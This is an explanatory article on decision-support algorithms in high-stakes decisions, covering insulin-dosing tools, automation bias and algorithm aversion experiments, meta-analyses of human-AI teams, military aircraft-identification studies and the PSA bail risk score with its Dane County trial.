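# Decision-support algorithms in high-stakes decisions and strategy: safety and accountability

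## What decision-support algorithms are and how they differ from systems that act alone

A decision-support algorithm is software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Judges in some American courts read a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss trial. Call screeners at child-protection hotlines see a number next to a family's file, and radiologists look at scans on which software has marked suspicious areas. Welfare offices, armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies use similar tools. The output is often a risk score, a number estimating how likely an outcome is for a given person or case. Sometimes it is prose from a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents.

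An autonomous system carries out its own choices without a person approving each one, so a bad choice causes harm unless another part of the design stops it. Bad advice from a decision-support algorithm causes harm only if a person acts on it, so the tool's safety depends on that person's habits, time and knowledge as well as on the software. Institutions therefore rely on human oversight, which means a person's duty and ability to check, correct or stop an algorithm's output. They also let that person override the algorithm, or decide against its recommendation. Whoever makes the decision is the obvious person to hold accountable for it, provided that he or she really could have decided otherwise.

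### The four stages of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system may be highly automated in one function and mostly manual in another.

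Before lunch, a person with type 1 diabetes has to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, because her body no longer makes it. Her glucose will stay high if she takes too little and can fall low enough to make her pass out if she takes too much. A sensor under her skin reads her glucose (acquisition). Software works out that the level is rising and that part of her last dose is still active (analysis), then computes a dose for the meal (selection). Either she presses a button to deliver the dose or a pump delivers it without her (implementation). A tool can therefore do the first three stages by itself and leave only the last to a person, and the decision will still look to an observer as if a human made it.

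Sheridan and Verplank's older model described automation as a single ladder of ten levels. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, writing on the site STS Roundtable, objects that one-dimensional ladders describe only situations in which more automation means less human control, and that even the four-stage refinement keeps full automation as the implied goal. His first objection seems right. The second is harder to reconcile with the four-stage model, because Parasuraman and colleagues made the consequences for human performance their primary test of how much to automate, and warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work.

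Most of the tools in courts, hospitals and welfare offices stop at the second or third stage. A risk score alone is analysis, but adding a label such as "high risk: detain" takes the tool into selection. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out that by the time a person sees a recommendation, the software has already picked out the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which builds a measure of human responsibility on the same four stages, allows information to pass both ways between person and machine. The machine's analysis or choice can become one more input to the human's, and the final action may come from the person, the machine or both.

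A system that formally only supports decisions can differ little from one that acts alone. The EDPS uses Wagner's (2019) term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that rely on a system's recommendations. It gives the example of HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to classify people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS interprets this as deference to the machine. It may have been, but frequent agreement is weak evidence by itself, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

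### One task done both ways

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies insulin-dosing software that acts alone and software that supports decisions as separate types of device, each with its own regulation. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers software that recommends adjustments to a patient's insulin, and bars makers from intending such a device for automated dosing.

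The Omnipod 5, a small insulin pump worn on the skin and run from an app, contains both a system that acts alone and a decision-support algorithm. In its Automated Mode, an algorithm on the pump controls insulin delivery using recent sensor readings (FDA, 2025). For meals, the app has a calculator that suggests a dose based on the carbohydrates the user enters, the glucose reading and its trend, the insulin still active and some personal settings, according to clearance text republished by the consultancy Innolitics. The user can then deliver the dose, change it or cancel. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, young Omnipod 5 users spent a median of 97% of their first three months in Automated Mode, but they or their carers still started a median of 4.7 doses a day by hand.

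With the calculator, the user has to catch any error when the suggested dose appears on the screen, because nobody else will check it before she takes it. The dose will be too large if she has overestimated the carbohydrates or the sensor reads falsely high. FDA lists incorrect interpretation of results among the risks of devices that make recommendations, and it requires makers to show that users can understand the recommendations and interpret them appropriately.

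With the automated pump, nobody sees the dose beforehand, so the designers have to catch errors in advance by building limits into the machine. For example, after 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 falls back to giving no more than a preprogrammed background rate, according to the clearance text at Innolitics. FDA also requires controllers to keep working safely when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds.

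The wearer still serves as a safeguard. One automated controller, also listed by Innolitics, is contraindicated for people who cannot notice alarms or cannot monitor their glucose as recommended. The wearer can also introduce errors, because every automated insulin system on the market still needs its user to announce meals and physical activity, according to *Real-World safety, patient-reported outcomes, and glycemic metrics*. A system can therefore automate the fourth stage completely and still depend on a person for part of the first.

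The calculator's user can check the dose before any insulin is delivered. In principle she can take as long as she likes, though in practice she may want to eat soon. The pump gives her no time to check before delivery, so she can respond only between the dose and its full effect. She cannot take the insulin back out, but if she notices a problem, she can stop further delivery and eat some sugar.

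FDA requires the automated controller to store its commands and the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms with their acknowledgements, and every loss of connection, and to keep these records long enough for an audit. FDA's special controls for recommending devices do not require such a log, though a particular product may keep one anyway (researchers could count how often young Omnipod users overrode the calculator). This difference is odd, because a bad decision is surely harder to reconstruct when a person acts on the software's recommendation. An investigator would need to know what the software suggested, what the user saw and what she changed.

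Responsibility for harm is less settled than the technical questions. FDA requires the automated controller's manufacturer to work with the makers of the sensor and pump on a plan for who will report adverse events, handle complaints and investigate them. The rule for the recommending device has no such requirement. The device's manufacturer must prove that the recommendations are clinically valid, but the user takes the final action. Neither rule determines who pays damages, which depends on product liability and negligence law.

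Published trials show how easily an event can be attributed to whoever acted last. *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, which reports on a trial of the Omnipod 5, lists seven episodes of severe low blood glucose among children in the extension phase and classifies all seven as unrelated to the device. Four followed exercise, one followed alcohol in manual mode, and two followed doses that the user had started. That classification may be correct. But if the device's calculator had proposed those two doses, "user-initiated" would describe only who pressed the button.

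### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Like the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples came from highly automated systems such as airliners, in which the crew had to take over at the worst moment. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she writes that having to jump into an emergency at the last minute "is something humans do not do well".

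Whether a case fits the term depends on how much control the person had, which is often disputable. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that she was supervising the car. She had some control and neglected it, but Uber had given her a job that made neglect more likely.

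Decision support makes the problem less visible because the person who signs the order has full formal control. The four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues (2024) are a usable test of whether that person could really have done otherwise. The operator needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the agency to overrule it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role.

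Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. On paper, advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. EDPS concludes that the advisers could not supervise the system in any meaningful way. When a jobseeker was put in the wrong category, however, an adviser had still formally approved it.

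### How reviewers go wrong

Even a reviewer with time and authority can rely too heavily on a machine. This is called automation bias, and human factors researchers divide it into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A diabetic who accepts an oversized dose because her app suggested it makes an error of commission. If she feels shaky and ignores it because no alarm has sounded, she makes an error of omission, which is harder to spot afterwards because there was no advice to disagree with.

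Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision, often after seeing the algorithm err. Overriding an algorithm counts as aversion only when its advice was the better choice. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the research lab of the French data protection authority, describes two biases, blind acceptance of algorithmic advice and rejection of it on principle, as rigid attitudes. It concludes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse.

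Institutions hope for complementarity, where a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone, but nothing guarantees it. The hope is intuitive because the software is consistent and tireless, while the person knows things about the case that aren't in the database. However, the EDPS lists the belief that these strengths will add up as a flawed assumption about oversight. It cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues (2023) that hybrid systems can "foster the worst of both worlds", with human slowness delaying the machine and human bias undoing its consistency.

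### When a reviewer reduces errors and when not

Simple algebra shows what complementarity requires. Suppose every case has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a reviewer looks at each answer the algorithm gives. Let a be the share of cases in which the algorithm errs, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the algorithm's right answers that the reviewer overrides.

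A wrong final answer can come about in two ways. The algorithm errs and the reviewer lets it through, which happens in a(1 − d) of all cases. Or the algorithm is right and the reviewer overturns it, which happens in (1 − a)f of them. The final error rate is the sum:

E = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

Without review the error rate would be a. Review therefore helps only if E is smaller than a, and cancelling terms reduces that to

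ad > (1 − a)f

In words, the reviewer must catch more errors than they introduce by overturning correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice (here, at rate 1 − d) and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice (at rate f).

Now put in some numbers. They are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and come from no experiment. Let the reviewer catch half of the algorithm's errors (d = 0.5) and spoil one right answer in twenty (f = 0.05). That sounds like a careful person. Over 1,000 cases the outcome depends on how good the algorithm was to begin with:

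| Algorithm's error rate (a) | Algorithm's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left | Final error rate (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 0.095 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 | 0.059 |

With the weaker algorithm, the reviewer reads 1,000 files and lowers the error rate only slightly, from 10% to 9.5%. With the better algorithm, the same reviewer, working equally well, nearly triples the 2% error rate. The break-even point is where the reviewer corrects as many errors as they introduce, so ad = (1 − a)f, which gives a = f/(d + f), or about 0.09. To improve on the 2% algorithm, a reviewer who catches half the errors would have to change no more than about one in a hundred right answers to wrong ones.

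This suggests reviewing only the cases in which the algorithm is likely to be wrong. An algorithm that errs in 2% of cases overall may err in 20% of some recognisable group, such as files with contradictory income records, and the same reviewer would help with those. The EDPS recommends a similar approach, in which systems attach confidence scores to their outputs and hand a case over to a person when it does not fit the criteria. It also cautions that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle reliably, and selective review would then miss the cases that need it most.

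The algebra also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. If a reviewer overrides at random at rate r, d and f both equal r, and the final error rate is a + r(1 − 2a). That is worse than no review for any algorithm that is right more than half the time. A reviewer who never overrides leaves the error rate unchanged, even though a human has now approved each decision. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* found that the young Omnipod users overrode their dose calculator at median rates of 2% to 4%, depending on age group. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were correcting bad suggestions or replacing good ones with worse ones.

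Complementarity is an even stricter test because the pair must also outperform the person working alone. If the reviewer in the first row of the table would have erred in only 8% of cases without software, the combined error rate of 9.5% is better than the algorithm's but worse than the person's. Testing for complementarity requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided unaided. Offices rarely collect that information, but 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis did so by having people answer before they saw the advice.

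### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights all errors equally, but errors usually differ in how much harm they do. An insulin dose that is far too large can put a child in hospital, while one that is slightly too small means an afternoon of high glucose. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it raises the total number of errors, if the errors it catches are more harmful than the ones it introduces. In the second row of the table, the reviewer catches 10 errors and creates 49, so each caught error would have to be about five times as harmful as each new one. That is plausible if the caught errors are missed heart attacks and the new ones are unnecessary blood tests.

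It also treats d and f as fixed, when they vary from person to person and from day to day. If a reviewer has twice as many files, d will probably fall. Automation bias gets worse under time pressure, according to work on aviation by Cummings (2017), cited by the EDPS. And d may decline over the years through deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on an algorithm. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem, in which designers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Laboratory experiments have measured over-reliance many times, but most of the participants were laypeople, so their d and f may not carry over to a judge or a nurse.

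The review can also affect a. The EDPS warns explicitly that an organisation may test its software less thoroughly if it expects people to catch mistakes. The reviewer then works with a worse algorithm than the one that would have been used without a reviewer. When a decision has more than two options, d must include only the corrections that end in a right answer, because someone who rightly rejects a bad dose, for example, may replace it with a different bad dose.

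Finally, people want human decision-makers for reasons unrelated to E. A parent whose child the state may remove, or a claimant about to lose a benefit, can reasonably demand to put their side to someone who has the power to change the outcome and must give reasons for it. The law in many places protects this right to be heard. The right could be worth having even where human review adds a few errors, although those errors also harm people. An office that keeps a human reviewer for this reason has to give the reviewer enough time to listen.

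## Laboratory experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

In a laboratory, researchers can record what people would decide alone, show them advice of known accuracy, and count how many decisions they change, which isn't possible in most offices. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments. On average, people do better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but the person and algorithm together do worse than the better of the two alone.

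### How a typical experiment works

For the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Each participant typed a first guess, read an estimate of 163 pounds, and then gave a final guess. Accurate final guesses earned a place in a raffle for $10. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the estimate, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged 415 earlier guesses. Because everyone saw the same number, any difference in how much the two groups changed their guesses came from the label.

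Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. They usually summarise each participant's response as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If someone first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight they gave the advice is 9/20, or 0.45. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

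In the photograph experiment, participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to the "algorithm" and 0.30 to the "people". Neither figure is high. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own estimate, which means giving it a weight of 0.5, and earlier research found that people move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. Here the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so the advice was much better than one person's guess. Our participant's error fell from 21 pounds to 12, but would have fallen to 1 if she had typed 163.

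Weight on advice measures how far people shift their estimates toward the advice, not whether they should. A weight of 0.9 is sensible when the advice is excellent but automation bias when it is wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the right answer and how accurate the person and the algorithm each are alone.

### What the experiments show when combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several designs or measured several outcomes.

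To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples. Human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, so the advice helped people. But the pairs scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity.

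About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the pairs did worse than the better party by 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the pairs did better by 0.19. This gain is based on 34 effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves a lot of routine filling-in, which a machine can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Courts and welfare offices mostly use decision support this way.

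The result depended even more on who was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One research team had used the same experimental design, and an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks, and two of their results show the contrast (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
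|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

The AI erred in 27% of cases both when detecting fake hotel reviews and when classifying birds. When people checked its answers, the error rate rose to 31% for hotel reviews and fell to 10% for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, consistent with these results, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, whereas people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one either.

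If this is right, a human reviewer tends to lose some of the software's advantage when the software outperforms staff, which is when institutions have the most reason to buy it. They are also unlikely to notice this loss. Gains over people alone were largest when the AI was stronger (0.74), so an office that compares this year's decisions with last year's will see an improvement. It would have to run the algorithm alone to find out that the improvement could have been bigger.

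Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor basis for deciding any particular case. The averages also mostly weight all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish favourable comparisons with people alone more readily than unfavourable ones, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better party.

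Most of that research predates the wide use of chatbots. In a follow-up restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. The confidence intervals for −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 overlap, and the newer figure comes from only 171 effects because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, so the difference does not establish a decline. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the shortfall has evidently persisted with much more capable software.

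### Why people reject some algorithms and follow others

A person and an algorithm working together can fall short because the person follows bad advice or rejects good advice. The best-known experiments on rejecting good advice are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first study, 361 participants played the role of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants later did, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

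The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was better than the human forecasters in all five studies, so rejecting it tended to cost participants money. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They suggest that a driver who chooses a slow detour will think little of it, but may stop using a GPS that recommends the same one.

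Logg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their participants relied more on advice when it was labelled as algorithmic, whether they were guessing weights, predicting the popularity of songs or predicting who would find whom attractive. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict one of these results expected participants to rely less on the algorithmic advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because people seem to start out trusting algorithms and become averse after seeing them make errors. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human forecaster. The people guessing a weight from a photograph made one estimate and got no feedback, so they never saw the algorithm fail. There are exceptions, such as a 1999 experiment cited by Logg and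 colleagues in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make errors.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg's participants compared an algorithm with other people, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves, and people tend to overrate their own judgement whoever is advising them. When Logg and colleagues let participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies people were still less willing to use the model after seeing it perform, even though the human forecaster was an anonymous stranger.

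Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

If visible errors cause aversion, users' opinion of a tool depends partly on which errors they see. A nurse finds out about a false alarm as soon as she reaches the bedside, so she could end up ignoring a useful tool. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim on an algorithm's advice may never learn of the mistake, and so could go on trusting a poor one.

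### Aircraft identification with an AI adviser

Military users have to rely on advice under time pressure, when mistakes can kill. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified military task that involved identifying aircraft. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, each showing a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice.

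Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but few participants were at the upper end, and only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

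Switching to the advised answer also does not by itself show automation bias. The researchers made the advice correct only half the time, but participants had averaged only 53% correct during practice, on a choice between two options. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little accuracy by following the advice of a system said to have "undergone extensive testing".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked separately at right and wrong advice. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

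When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8% of rounds and the public in 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also include rounds in which the advice was right. Sensibly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. The young members of the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

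The paper's other main result is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, and conclude that it is far more common than automation bias. They count correct advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. If each cadet had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those came with AI advice, there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, where keeping the same answer is not a sign of aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

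A study of military decision-making provides better evidence of aversion, in a more realistic setting. It found strong aversion to algorithmic recommendations, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). People may simply become more careful when lives are at stake, and whether that helps or does harm depends on the quality of the advice.

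### Do the proposed remedies work?

Designers often add explanations to recommendations, hoping that users will notice when the reasoning is poor. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people using AI performed compared with people alone, or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. Perhaps a language model's explanations in ordinary sentences are more useful than the displays of older tools, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways from those without them.

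Explanations can also persuade people to accept advice that they should reject. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are simplistic or demanding to read can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the study that Schneier on Security quotes, however, explanations reduced aversion to algorithmic advice. Both results would follow if explanations mainly make people more willing to agree, which helps when users ignore good advice but does harm when they already accept too much.

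Confidence displays show the user the software's estimated chance of being right about a case. They also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, though they should help if the estimate tracks accuracy and the user acts on it. Horowitz and Kahn instead gave a general description of how well tested the adviser was. For AI advice, the more reassuring description raised switching by less than two percentage points.

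Such measures have a poor record overall. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. An office that adds an explanation panel without testing it has little reason to expect an improvement.

Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice, so that they have a view of their own to compare it with. Similarly, Romeo and Conti's review found that the most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. But people who decide first can still follow wrong advice. In the aircraft experiments, all the participants answered before the advice arrived, and the young members of the public still switched to visibly wrong answers in 18% of the rounds with wrong advice. Those experiments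 also don't show how much deciding first helped, because no participants saw the advice first.

Requiring people to commit to a first guess before they see the algorithm's advice could also make them too stubborn. People who commit to a first guess usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's, even when moving further would make them more accurate. A rule that protects people from bad advice may therefore also keep them from using good advice, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the algorithm is wrong.

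Requiring officers to judge each file before seeing the algorithm's recommendation also takes time. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to judge a file unaided and three to check a recommendation (these figures are invented). If she must judge first, each file takes ten minutes plus the time she spends on the comparison, so the tool no longer saves any time. With a full caseload, she will be tempted to enter a quick guess to get to the recommendation, which would make the first judgement useless as a safeguard. Applying the rule only to cases where an error would do serious harm would limit the extra time.

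Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing such changes might help a lot in an organisation whose staff refuse to use a good model. But the changes may make some forecasts worse, so it makes sense to keep the permitted adjustment small and record whether it helps.

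The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't test the effect of training, because nobody was randomly assigned to become a cadet. The cadets had volunteered for the study, and they scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues present training only as a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by training a randomly chosen half of one class and comparing the two halves.

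Dividing the work may be more promising than any of these. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, division of labour was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better of the two. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding about strengths, because a person who does only what she does better than the AI has fewer chances to spoil its good answers.

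### What a short experiment cannot show

The stakes in these experiments were small. Dietvorst's participants could earn $10 for accurate forecasts, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. Perhaps more importantly, nobody had to defend a decision afterwards. An officer who overrides a "high risk" label and turns out to be wrong may lose her job, while one who follows it can cite the software in her defense. Unlike the participants, officers therefore have a reason to agree with the software to protect themselves.

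Laboratory algorithms also tend to err more often than a tool an institution would buy. The aircraft adviser, for example, was wrong half the time. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, experiments in which the algorithm errs often keep participants unusually alert and understate how many rare errors a reviewer would miss at work. They may also overstate aversion to algorithms, because participants see many failures in a few rounds.

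Most participants are also laypeople. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

Finally, the experiments are short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, but a caseworker may use the same tool every day for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that users change as they gain experience. They define four effects that a trial should separate. An invented example shows how they work. Six months after an office introduces a tool, we test four randomly chosen groups of clerks on the same day:

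| Clerks' use of the tool before the test day | Tool available on the test day? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 70% |
| Never | Yes | 78% |
| Every day | Yes | 73% |
| Every day | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is what the tool does for someone who has never used it, 78 − 70, a gain of 8 points. A one-day experiment would have measured only this effect. The habituation effect is the change that six months of use makes in people who still have the tool, 73 − 78, a loss of 5 points. These two effects add up to the global effect, the 3 points that the office gains overall. The skilling effect compares experienced users who have lost the tool with people who never had it, 66 − 70, a loss of 4 points and a sign of deskilling.

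In practice the opposite might happen, because users can also learn which recommendations to distrust. Wang and Baiocchi use mathematics and simulations, so they do not establish which change is more common, but they do show that a popular type of trial gives misleading answers under either. In that design, each person gets advice on a randomly chosen set of cases, and the researchers compare those cases with the rest. If relying on the tool has weakened the person's unaided judgement, the cases without advice are no longer a fair baseline, and the tool will look better than it is.

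They propose instead assigning some people to use the tool throughout, others to never use it, and the rest to start or stop using it at staggered times. An institution could run such a trial during a gradual rollout, when some staff have to wait for the software anyway, but getting staff to stop using it would be harder.

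## Risk scores for judges deciding on bail and sentence

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court officer decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and on what terms. Releasing the wrong person can lead to a missed hearing or a new crime, but a defendant who would have caused no trouble can lose a job or a home by being jailed. Much of the decision involves predicting behavior from a few recorded facts, which formulas tend to do well, so many courts now give the judge a risk score.

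### From a criminal record to a recommendation

One of the best-known scores is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, count dozens of jurisdictions that have adopted it, including three entire states. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the formula, which is public, leaves out race and sex and uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison.

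Each fact adds points to one or more of three totals. A hypothetical defendant, aged 21, is arrested for shoplifting while another charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year.

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
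| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale of 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

The report includes a violence flag if the third total is at least four points. He has two, so his report has no flag. If he were 23 and everything else were the same, his score for a new arrest would be 4 instead of 5.

The PSA provides scores but no recommendations, so each jurisdiction writes its own table to convert the scores into advice about bail and supervision. Dane County in Wisconsin calls its table the Decision Making Framework. Because these tables reflect local law, resources and tolerance for risk, two counties can give opposite advice about the same person. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the facts that produced them and the recommendation, and is free to override it.

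Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* says that giving judges more information "can only result in better, more informed decisions", a claim that Dane County tested.

### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a process similar to a coin flip determined whether the commissioner who held a defendant's first hearing in Dane County received the PSA printout. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab followed each case for two years.

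Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. Their counts show how often commissioners demanded cash bail:

| Recommendation | Cash bail, no printout | Cash bail, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The commissioners set cash bail more often when the recommendation was for it and less often when the recommendation was against it, but they still rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. The two changes cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants with cash bail stayed at about 25%.

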